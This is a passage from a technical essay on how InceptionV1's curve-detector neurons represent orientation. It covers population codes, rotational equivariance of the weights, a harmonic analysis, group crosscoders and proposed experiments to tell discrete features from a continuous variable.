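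Simoncelli and Farid treated the same symmetry as a defect. Earlier steerable filters were either symmetric or antisymmetric, so their squared response repeated every 180 degrees for any image. At the end of a line, the response peaked in two directions, although the line extends in only one. At a right-angled corner, it had one peak halfway between the two arms and another opposite the first. They fixed this by combining odd and even harmonics. With ten filters, their method handled the end of a line correctly but still blurred crosses and corners. With 18, it separated the arms of both and found all three arms of a Y-shaped or T-shaped junction.

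Their numbers don't transfer directly to curve neurons because they squared the filter outputs, but the trade-off does. In our model, two equally strong curves less than 40 degrees apart produce a single bump across the detectors. This bump is wider than that of a single gentle arc, but a single tight arc also produces a wide bump, so a later layer couldn't always distinguish two curves from one tight arc.

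A curve neuron responds to sharp corners in two bands of orientation, which is some evidence that mixed3b represents a profile. If the two sides of a corner were encoded on a flat circle, the neuron would respond in one band, halfway between these two. The neuron evidently responds to each side separately, although it responds most strongly where the two bands meet.

### What neuroscientists learned about multiple values

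Neuroscientists have faced the same question about population codes, which are groups of neurons with overlapping tuning curves. Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998), in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes*, argue that treating such a group as representing one value is often inadequate. For example, a rat may not know which of two places it is in, so its neurons should represent uncertainty about its single location, whereas a monkey watching a cloud of dots may actually be seeing many directions of motion at once.

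They show exactly how the standard method fails. It assumes that one value x caused all the activity and that each neuron fires at random around the rate given by its Gaussian tuning curve. For neurons with activities rᵢ, preferred values xᵢ and tuning width σ, the decoded distribution is itself a Gaussian, with

mean = Σ rᵢxᵢ / Σ rᵢ and variance = σ² / Σ rᵢ

If one group of neurons at −60 degrees and another at 60 degrees are equally active, the method estimates an orientation of 0 degrees, where there is nothing. More activity also reduces the variance, so the method gives the wrong estimate with higher confidence.

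Zemel and colleagues suggest that the total activity represents how much stimulus is present, and the pattern of activity represents how the stimulus is distributed over values. This reading would suit a ring of curve detectors. With ten Gaussian detectors 20 degrees wide, the total response to a single arc stays within half a percent of its average as the arc turns, so it measures the arc's strength regardless of orientation. Two arcs double the total and produce two peaks in the pattern.

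The suggestion requires, for curves as well, that something fix how much activity one stimulus should cause. Otherwise, a total activity of 2 could mean two clear arcs or one arc with twice the contrast. Zemel and colleagues also point out that low activity might mean uncertainty about whether a stimulus is there. The intensity r in the continuous reading has to cover all of these meanings.

They also warn that responses to several stimuli may not simply add. In one visual area of the monkey brain, motion at right angles to a neuron's preferred direction can suppress its response. Curve neurons may behave similarly, since curves far from the preferred orientation push neuron 379's value well below zero before ReLU. A real ring might therefore produce weaker responses than the formula for x predicts. Fel and colleagues drew one arc at a time, so their measurements can't show how large this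 effect is.

The usual explanation of why brains use population codes is that neurons are noisy and averaging many of them gives a more accurate value. *Distributional Population Codes and Multiple Motion Models* favors a second explanation, that the population carries extra information, including several values at once. InceptionV1 has no noise when it classifies a picture, so the usual explanation doesn't apply to it. The second might explain why the layer has about ten curve neurons when two or three would be enough to store a single angle.

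The two readings differ less if the layer carries a profile, a function that gives the strength of the curves at each orientation. With only one curve at a time, a single continuous feature can only move along rays through the loop, while separate features can vary independently. When several curves can add, sums of points on the loop fill a solid region with as many dimensions as the loop spans. The continuous reading then describes a function on the circle, and the discrete reading describes about ten numbers. If the function has only four harmonics, its values at nine evenly spaced orientations contain exactly the same information.

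### Measurements that could separate the readings

The same May 2023 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* proposes a general way to find the right number of features. The method treats a dictionary and its activations as a compressed description of the data, and measures how much information it takes to write them down. On artificial 32-dimensional data made from a known number of sparse features, the best trade-off between information and error occurred when the dictionary had that same number of features. Anthropic's researchers suggested that a similar result in a real network would be significant evidence for real features.

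This probably would not work for curves. The artificial features were randomly chosen sparse factors, whereas neighbouring curve detectors nearly always fire together. A dictionary with extra directions can describe an arc using fewer active features than the neurons do, so the best dictionary size might differ from the number of neurons even if each neuron were a separate feature. If the loop is perfectly uniform, ten detectors and one continuous variable produce the same vectors, so no measurement of those vectors can distinguish them.

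The speed of the activation vector as an arc turns is more promising, because we can calculate how uneven separate detectors would make it. For detectors on perpendicular axes,

speed² = Σ f′(θ − θᵢ)²

where f′ is the slope of the tuning curve. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* gives the same rule for biological populations: the squared distance between neighbouring stimuli is the sum of the squared slopes.

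At a detector's preferred angle, the slope of its tuning curve is zero, so the response vector moves only because the neighbouring detectors' responses change. Midway between two preferred angles, both detectors are on the steep part of their curves, so the vector moves faster. For ten detectors spaced 36 degrees apart, with tuning curves 20 degrees wide and a peak response of 1, the vector moves 0.025 per degree at a preferred angle and 0.043 per degree midway, which is 1.7 times as fast. In a code with no special angles, the vector would move at the same speed everywhere.

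The difference comes entirely from harmonics above the fourth, because ten detectors are more than enough to represent four harmonics uniformly. In the model, those higher harmonics make up only 3% of the variance but about 17% of the average squared speed, because a harmonic that completes ω cycles per turn contributes to squared speed in proportion to ω². Keeping only the first four harmonics in an experiment would therefore remove the whole effect.

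The test is also very sensitive to the width of the tuning.

| Width of each detector | Speed midway divided by speed at a peak |
|---|---|
| 15° | 4.3 |
| 20° | 1.7 |
| 25° | 1.2 |
| 30° | 1.03 |

Ten detectors, each 30 degrees wide, would look almost perfectly continuous, so an even speed around the loop would not rule out separate detectors. It also wouldn't reveal the loop's overall shape. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* gives examples of paths that bend differently but have the same distances between neighbouring stimuli throughout.

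The figure of 1.7 assumes that the detectors are equally spaced, have equal peak responses and lie on perpendicular axes. Only the last condition is certain to hold for neurons, and it may not hold for dictionary features. In mixed3b, the known curve neurons leave large gaps between their preferred orientations, so the speed along their part of the loop should vary irregularly. We can predict this pattern from their tuning curves, but confirming it would only confirm the formula.

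The informative measurement would be how quickly the activations of all 480 neurons change as a curve rotates. If the other 470 neurons change most at the orientations where the ten curve neurons change least, the layer as a whole may represent all orientations alike, and the ten neurons' preferred angles would matter little beyond their own axes. If the whole layer's activations change more slowly at those ten angles than between them, the preferred angles are special in the layer's geometry too. That would favour the discrete reading, especially if separately trained networks showed the same slowing at the same angles.

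An uneven speed could have other causes, but they should leave different patterns. If the network gives more of the loop to common orientations, the speed should be higher at orientations that occur more often in photographs. The square pixel grid could also produce a pattern that repeats every 90 degrees. Coarse sampling can distort orientation tuning, so Simoncelli and Farid first drew their filters on a 63-by-63 grid, then blurred and shrank them to 7 by 7. Drawn arcs would need smooth edges for the same reason.

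Photographs allow another test, which doesn't rely on single arcs. In the model, a curve that activates one detector must also activate its neighbours to some extent. Even for a curve exactly at the preferred angle, each neighbour responds at 20% of the peak, and for any other curve the two neighbours together respond more strongly in proportion. Whatever mixture of curves is present, if their effects add, then

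xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁ ≥ 0.4 xᵢ

A curve neuron that often fired strongly while both its neighbours were silent would break this rule. It would be responding to something that an orientation profile doesn't contain, such as the rim of a cup, and we would have a reason to count it separately. An experimenter would first need to set the limit for each neuron from its measured tuning, using gentle arcs as well as tight ones, because gentle arcs activate the neighbours least. The experimenter should also exclude weak responses, since ReLU can silence a neighbour that a stronger curve would activate.

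## How the network builds and uses its curve detectors

A ring of detectors and a continuous loop can produce the same activation vectors, so we may never learn which description fits InceptionV1 better by recording more activations. The weights also provide evidence, because they show how the network builds its curve detectors and how later layers use them. If the ten curve neurons express one variable, a single rule about angles should predict most of the wiring, whereas separate features could each be wired differently.

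### From edges to curves

The network starts with Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge or stripe at one angle. It combines these into rough line detectors, then into cleaner line detectors and small early curve detectors, and finally into the curve detectors of mixed3b. *Curve Circuits* traces this sequence through the weights. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the article in the Alignment Newsletter, the circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

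In the last step, early curve detectors feed into the curve detectors in mixed3b. *Zoom In* shows the weights from one early detector to a mixed3b detector with the same orientation. They form a 5 by 5 grid in which the positive weights trace an arc, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. A small curve detected anywhere along that arc therefore raises the later detector's input. Early detectors for curves that face the opposite way have negative weights along the same arc. When the two detectors' orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that the early detector matches better.

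The negative weights could explain why the echoes disappear in mixed3b. Suppose each early detector responds with 1 to a curve at its own orientation and with 0.3 to a curve at the opposite one. Suppose also that a later detector adds the output of the early detector with the same orientation and subtracts the output of the opposite one. A curve at the later detector's orientation then gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the opposite curve gives 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which ReLU sets to zero.

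Curve detectors draw on features other than angle. *Curve Detectors* describes two kinds of early curve unit in conv2d2. One responds most strongly to several nested curves at the same orientation, which may help later detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. The other responds most strongly to a line with smaller lines sticking out at right angles, and the detectors in mixed3b keep a weak preference for these small lines. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible reasons for this preference, such as wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, but favour none of them.

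To check the researchers' account of the circuit, one of them set the weights of the hand-built curve neurons without looking at the learned weights. These neurons behaved much like the learned ones on drawn arcs, but according to Shah they handled colours and textures less well. The simple account therefore seems to cover the geometry of curve detection, while other learned weights make the detectors robust. These other weights may include the many small connections that Olah and colleagues left unexplained.

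### One pattern of weights, rotated

Shah credits much of this simplicity to equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(gx) = g f(x)

For curves, x is the image, g is a rotation and f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' responses. If the detectors were spaced 36 degrees apart, rotating the image by 36 degrees would move every response one place along the list. Olah's 2020 article on equivariance describes InceptionV1's curve detectors this way and says the equation holds at least approximately.

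The weights have a matching symmetry:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here T replaces each neuron with its rotated partner. For example, the weights from an early curve detector at 0 degrees to a later one at 40 degrees match those from 90 degrees to 130 degrees, once we also rotate the 5 by 5 grid of weights by 90 degrees. Anyone who understands the circuit for one detector can therefore rotate it to work out the others. Shah estimates that equivariance reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

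Olah's article illustrates the symmetry with four early and four later curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. Each later detector has positive weights from the early detector at its own orientation and negative weights from the opposite one, and the spatial pattern of these weights rotates with the detector's orientation. But the researchers chose these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so we can't tell from this example how closely other curve detectors follow the rule.

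The detectors could be separate features even if their wiring were perfectly symmetric. If photographs contain similar curves at every angle, that could lead training to produce the same wiring pattern for each of ten separate detectors. But the symmetry makes it harder to argue that each detector has a distinct role, because their wiring would differ only in angle.

Olah and his coauthors also trained a network in which half of the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way at any rotation. It learned curve detectors again, along with detectors for object boundaries, sharp bends and the direction of fur. They fixed the number at 16, so the experiment doesn't show how many rotated copies a network would learn without that constraint. It does suggest that a curve family can form without the particular ten angles found in InceptionV1, although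 the untuned network classified images very poorly.

### A gain for each harmonic

If the weights depend only on the difference between two angles, we can describe them without mentioning individual detectors. Suppose there are N early detectors and N later ones, both evenly spaced, and ignore position in the image for now. The input to later detector i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ w(i − j) xⱼ

where xⱼ is the response of early detector j. In the table of weights, each row is the row above shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

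Now suppose the early responses form a cosine wave that goes around the ring k times, so that xⱼ = cos kθⱼ. If clockwise and anticlockwise differences have equal weights, the result is

yᵢ = G_k cos kθᵢ, with G_k = Σ w(m) cos(360° × km/N)

where the sum runs over all N differences m. The wave keeps its shape, and only its height changes, by the factor G_k. In the language of linear algebra, the waves are eigenvectors of the table and the gains G_k are its eigenvalues. (If the two directions have different weights, the wave also shifts around the ring.) We can write any set of early responses as a sum of these waves, so the list of gains contains exactly the same information as the table of weights. Olah's article notes the general fact behind this, that a Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication.

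Take eight detectors with invented weights that resemble the real pattern.

| Angle between the two detectors | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The full table has 64 entries but only these five different values. The formula turns them into five gains.

| Harmonic | Constant | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
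| Gain | 1.00 | 2.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0 |

We can explain the loss of the echoes in two equivalent ways. In terms of detectors, a curve facing the wrong way activates an early detector with a negative weight. In terms of harmonics, an echo 30% as high as the main response multiplies the even harmonics by 1.3 and the odd ones by 0.7. The weights then amplify the first harmonic about five times as much as the second, which more than reverses the change.

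The real circuit needs more than one gain per harmonic because the weights also depend on position. Rotating the image by 90 degrees moves whatever was above the centre to one side, so the table of weights for a single position isn't circulant, and we have to sum the weights over all positions to get one that is.

To keep the spatial information, we can describe the input by two waves, one that repeats k times around the orientations and one that repeats l times around the positions. If the symmetry is perfect, such an input affects only harmonic k + l of the later detectors. Each output harmonic then has several gains, one for each combination of k and l that adds up to it. There are still far fewer gains than weights.

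### Where the real weights depart from the pattern

The ten curve neurons in mixed3b are unevenly spaced in angle, which breaks the circulant pattern even if one smooth function of angle predicts every weight. If one detector were missing from an evenly spaced ring of ten, a wave at one harmonic would also produce output at the others, each a ninth as large as the main output if the gains are equal. The real gaps are larger, though double curve detectors partly fill them.

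Olah's article warns that one curve detector may be wired slightly differently from the others or have a small exception to the shared pattern, and that treating the family as equivariant could hide this. The image grid also makes the rotational symmetry inexact, because a 5 by 5 grid of weights fits exactly onto itself only after turns of 90 degrees.

The weight diagrams are also slightly simplified. Between mixed3a and the curve neurons, the network compresses the signal into fewer channels, applies ReLU, and then applies the 5 by 5 filters. To make the diagrams, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which they acknowledge leaves out the ReLU.

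ReLU is the most serious problem for the harmonic description. Suppose the inputs to a ring of detectors contain only the first harmonic. After ReLU, each detector's tuning curve is the positive half of a cosine wave, and about 15% of its variance is in the second harmonic. The gains describe each linear step correctly, but every ReLU mixes the harmonics. To follow the signal through a ReLU, we have to return to the individual detectors, apply ReLU and calculate the harmonics again.

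ReLU preserves the rotational symmetry. It applies the same function to each detector's response, so shifting the responses one place around the ring before ReLU gives the same result as shifting them afterwards. For a ring of ten detectors, the symmetry is exact only for rotations by multiples of 36 degrees.

Researchers could next measure how much of the variation in the weights a single function of angle and position can explain, a figure Olah's article does not give. They could also replace each curve neuron's weights with a rotated average of the whole family's weights and measure how much later layers change. A small change would mean that the departures from this average are mostly accidents of training, while a large change would mean that some detectors have roles of their own.

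### What a circle detector takes from the family

Circle detectors combine many curve detectors, whose responses change with rotation, into a unit whose response doesn't, since a circle looks the same at every angle. Olah's article describes this circuit at several sizes. Early detectors for small curves feed small-circle detectors in mixed3a, and the curve detectors in mixed3b feed large-circle detectors in mixed4a. Similar circuits detect evolutes, the researchers' name for arrangements of curves facing away from the middle.

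A circle detector can't simply add up all the curve responses, because a patch full of unrelated curves would then look like a circle. It needs each curve to be in the right place. On a ring, the hollow side of every piece of the edge faces the centre. Let δ be the angle between the direction in which a curve's hollow side faces and the direction from that curve to the centre. If the circuit is perfectly symmetric, the weight at a given distance from the centre depends only on δ:

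v(δ) = v₀ + v₁ cos δ + v₂ cos 2δ + …

For a circle detector v₁ is positive, so curves that face the centre raise the response. For an evolute detector it is negative.

This formula also has two descriptions. We can say that the circle detector adds up differently oriented curve neurons from different positions. Or, if θ is the curve's direction and γ is the direction to the centre, we can write

cos δ = cos γ cos θ + sin γ sin θ

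and say that it reads the two coordinates of the first harmonic at each position, with weights that depend on where the position is. Higher harmonics make the detector stricter about the angle. Either way, it uses the orientation of the curves at every position, although its own output carries no orientation.

No curve detector has a special role in this circuit. If we rotated the positions and swapped every detector for its rotated partner, the circle detector would respond the same way. Olah and colleagues also list spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces among the later uses of curves, and detecting them requires similar combinations of orientations.

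The detector for the tops of cups and pans may be an exception. If most of its weight is on upward-facing curves, the network uses that orientation differently from the others. The same curve neurons could therefore act as samples of a continuous variable for one later unit and as separate features for another.

### One feature and a rotation

Equivariance suggests a third description, in which the network has one curve feature and a rule for rotating it:

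x(θ) = R(θ) x(0)

Here x(0) is the vector for a curve at 0 degrees, and the matrix R(θ) turns it into the vector for a curve at θ. These matrices must satisfy R(α)R(β) = R(α + β), and a full turn must leave the vector unchanged. For ten evenly spaced detectors, R(36°) shifts each response to the next detector. R(θ) rotates the first harmonic by θ within its plane, the second by 2θ, and so on.

On this description, the ten detectors are the curve feature rotated to ten different angles, and the loop is the same feature rotated to every possible angle. The matrix that rotates the curve feature should also rotate the vectors for boundaries, sharp bends and fur, so an inventory of the layer could list each family of features once and list rotation separately.

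Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, adapted the crosscoder to build a dictionary that includes rotations from the start. A crosscoder, introduced in a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, is a sparse autoencoder that reads from and reconstructs several layers at once to find features they share. Gorton replaced the layers with rotated and mirrored versions of the same image.

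She used 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, both with and without a mirror flip, which gives 32 versions of each image. The crosscoder sees only mixed3b's activation vector a(I) for the original image I and has to predict the vectors for all 32 versions:

a(gI) ≈ b_g + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,g

Each fᵢ is the activation of one dictionary feature, calculated from the original image alone. The direction dᵢ,g gives that feature's contribution after the transformation g. Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, which describe what happens to a pattern as the image turns or flips.

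To keep the comparison fair, Gorton followed the same point in the picture as it moved and excluded the corners, where rotation causes edge effects.

She then compared features by arranging one feature's blocks in all 32 possible ways and taking the highest cosine similarity. Two curve features at different angles can match almost perfectly after the right rotation. On a two-dimensional map based on this measure, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had sorted by hand. An ordinary sparse autoencoder for the same layer showed structure among its curve features, but the borders between families were less clear.

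Part of this improvement may come from the way Gorton drew the maps. For the ordinary autoencoder, she used plain cosine similarity, which doesn't account for rotation. For the crosscoder, she used a measure designed to place rotated copies close together, which would tend to produce tighter families even if the dictionary had learned nothing new.

Gorton also compared the blocks within individual features. For curve features, a block matched itself only after a 360-degree rotation, while for line features it also matched after 180 degrees. The line result is nearly automatic, because a line looks the same after a half turn. The curve result is more informative, because it shows that the layer distinguishes curves that open upward from curves that open downward. This agrees with the absence of echoes in mixed3b's curve neurons.

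Group crosscoders don't show whether orientation is one continuous variable. The dictionary can still contain many curve features, which Gorton matches afterwards, and the method tests only 16 evenly spaced rotations. The rotational pattern among the features also comes partly from the data. Starting with a photograph already rotated by 22.5 degrees gives the same 32 versions in a different order, so features whose blocks are shifted copies of each other could appear for almost any network. Evidence that InceptionV1 relies on this pattern would have to come from later layers, which Gorton's experiment doesn't examine.

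### Moving the angle directly

The most informative experiment would place an angle between two detectors into mixed3b and see whether later layers respond as they do to a real curve at that angle. It could proceed as follows:

1. Record the layer's activations for drawn arcs at many angles, but leave out arcs near the test angle.
2. Fit a smooth loop to these recordings and calculate the missing activations.
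3. Show the network an arc at another angle, replace its curve activations with the calculated ones, and run the later layers.
4. Compare the responses of units in mixed4a with their responses to a real arc at the test angle.

The researchers have to leave out the arcs near the test angle for the experiment to test anything. If they copied all the activations from a real arc at that angle, later layers would receive the same numbers as before and would have to give the same responses.

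Changing the arc represented in mixed3b would also require changing many positions at once. The layer has one position for every 8 pixels in each direction, while its curve detectors prefer arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. Changing only one position would leave its neighbours representing the old arc, and later layers would receive an impossible shape.

The test should include a simple average of the two neighbouring arcs for comparison. If detectors are 20 degrees wide and 36 degrees apart, a real arc midway between two preferred angles gives both detectors a response of 0.67. Averaging their activations for the two neighbouring arcs gives 0.60, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart. With a gap of 60 degrees, the values are 0.32 and 0.51 respectively, so it would be better to run the test in one of the large gaps in the curve family.

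If units in mixed4a responded to the calculated activations as they do to a real arc, the network could use angles between those the detectors prefer. If their responses stayed almost constant around each detector's preferred angle and then jumped, later layers would be treating orientation as a set of categories. If the calculated activations worked well at most angles but had too little effect in the gaps, that would suggest that the network has separate features there that the fitted loop missed. Broadly tuned features would be harder to detect this way, because they would also respond to arcs outside the omitted range.

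Success would not completely rule out separate detectors, since a ring of overlapping detectors also gives usable responses between its preferred angles. As a baseline, researchers could replace the learned neurons with the hand-built curve neurons, which were written as separate detectors, and repeat the test. If the results were the same, the test would not distinguish a continuous variable from a well-spaced ring of detectors.

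Neither *Curve Detectors* nor Gorton's two papers on mixed3b report an experiment like this. Gorton's crosscoder predicts how activations change but does not alter them inside the network. The closest experiments are still those on the circular representations of days and months in language models.
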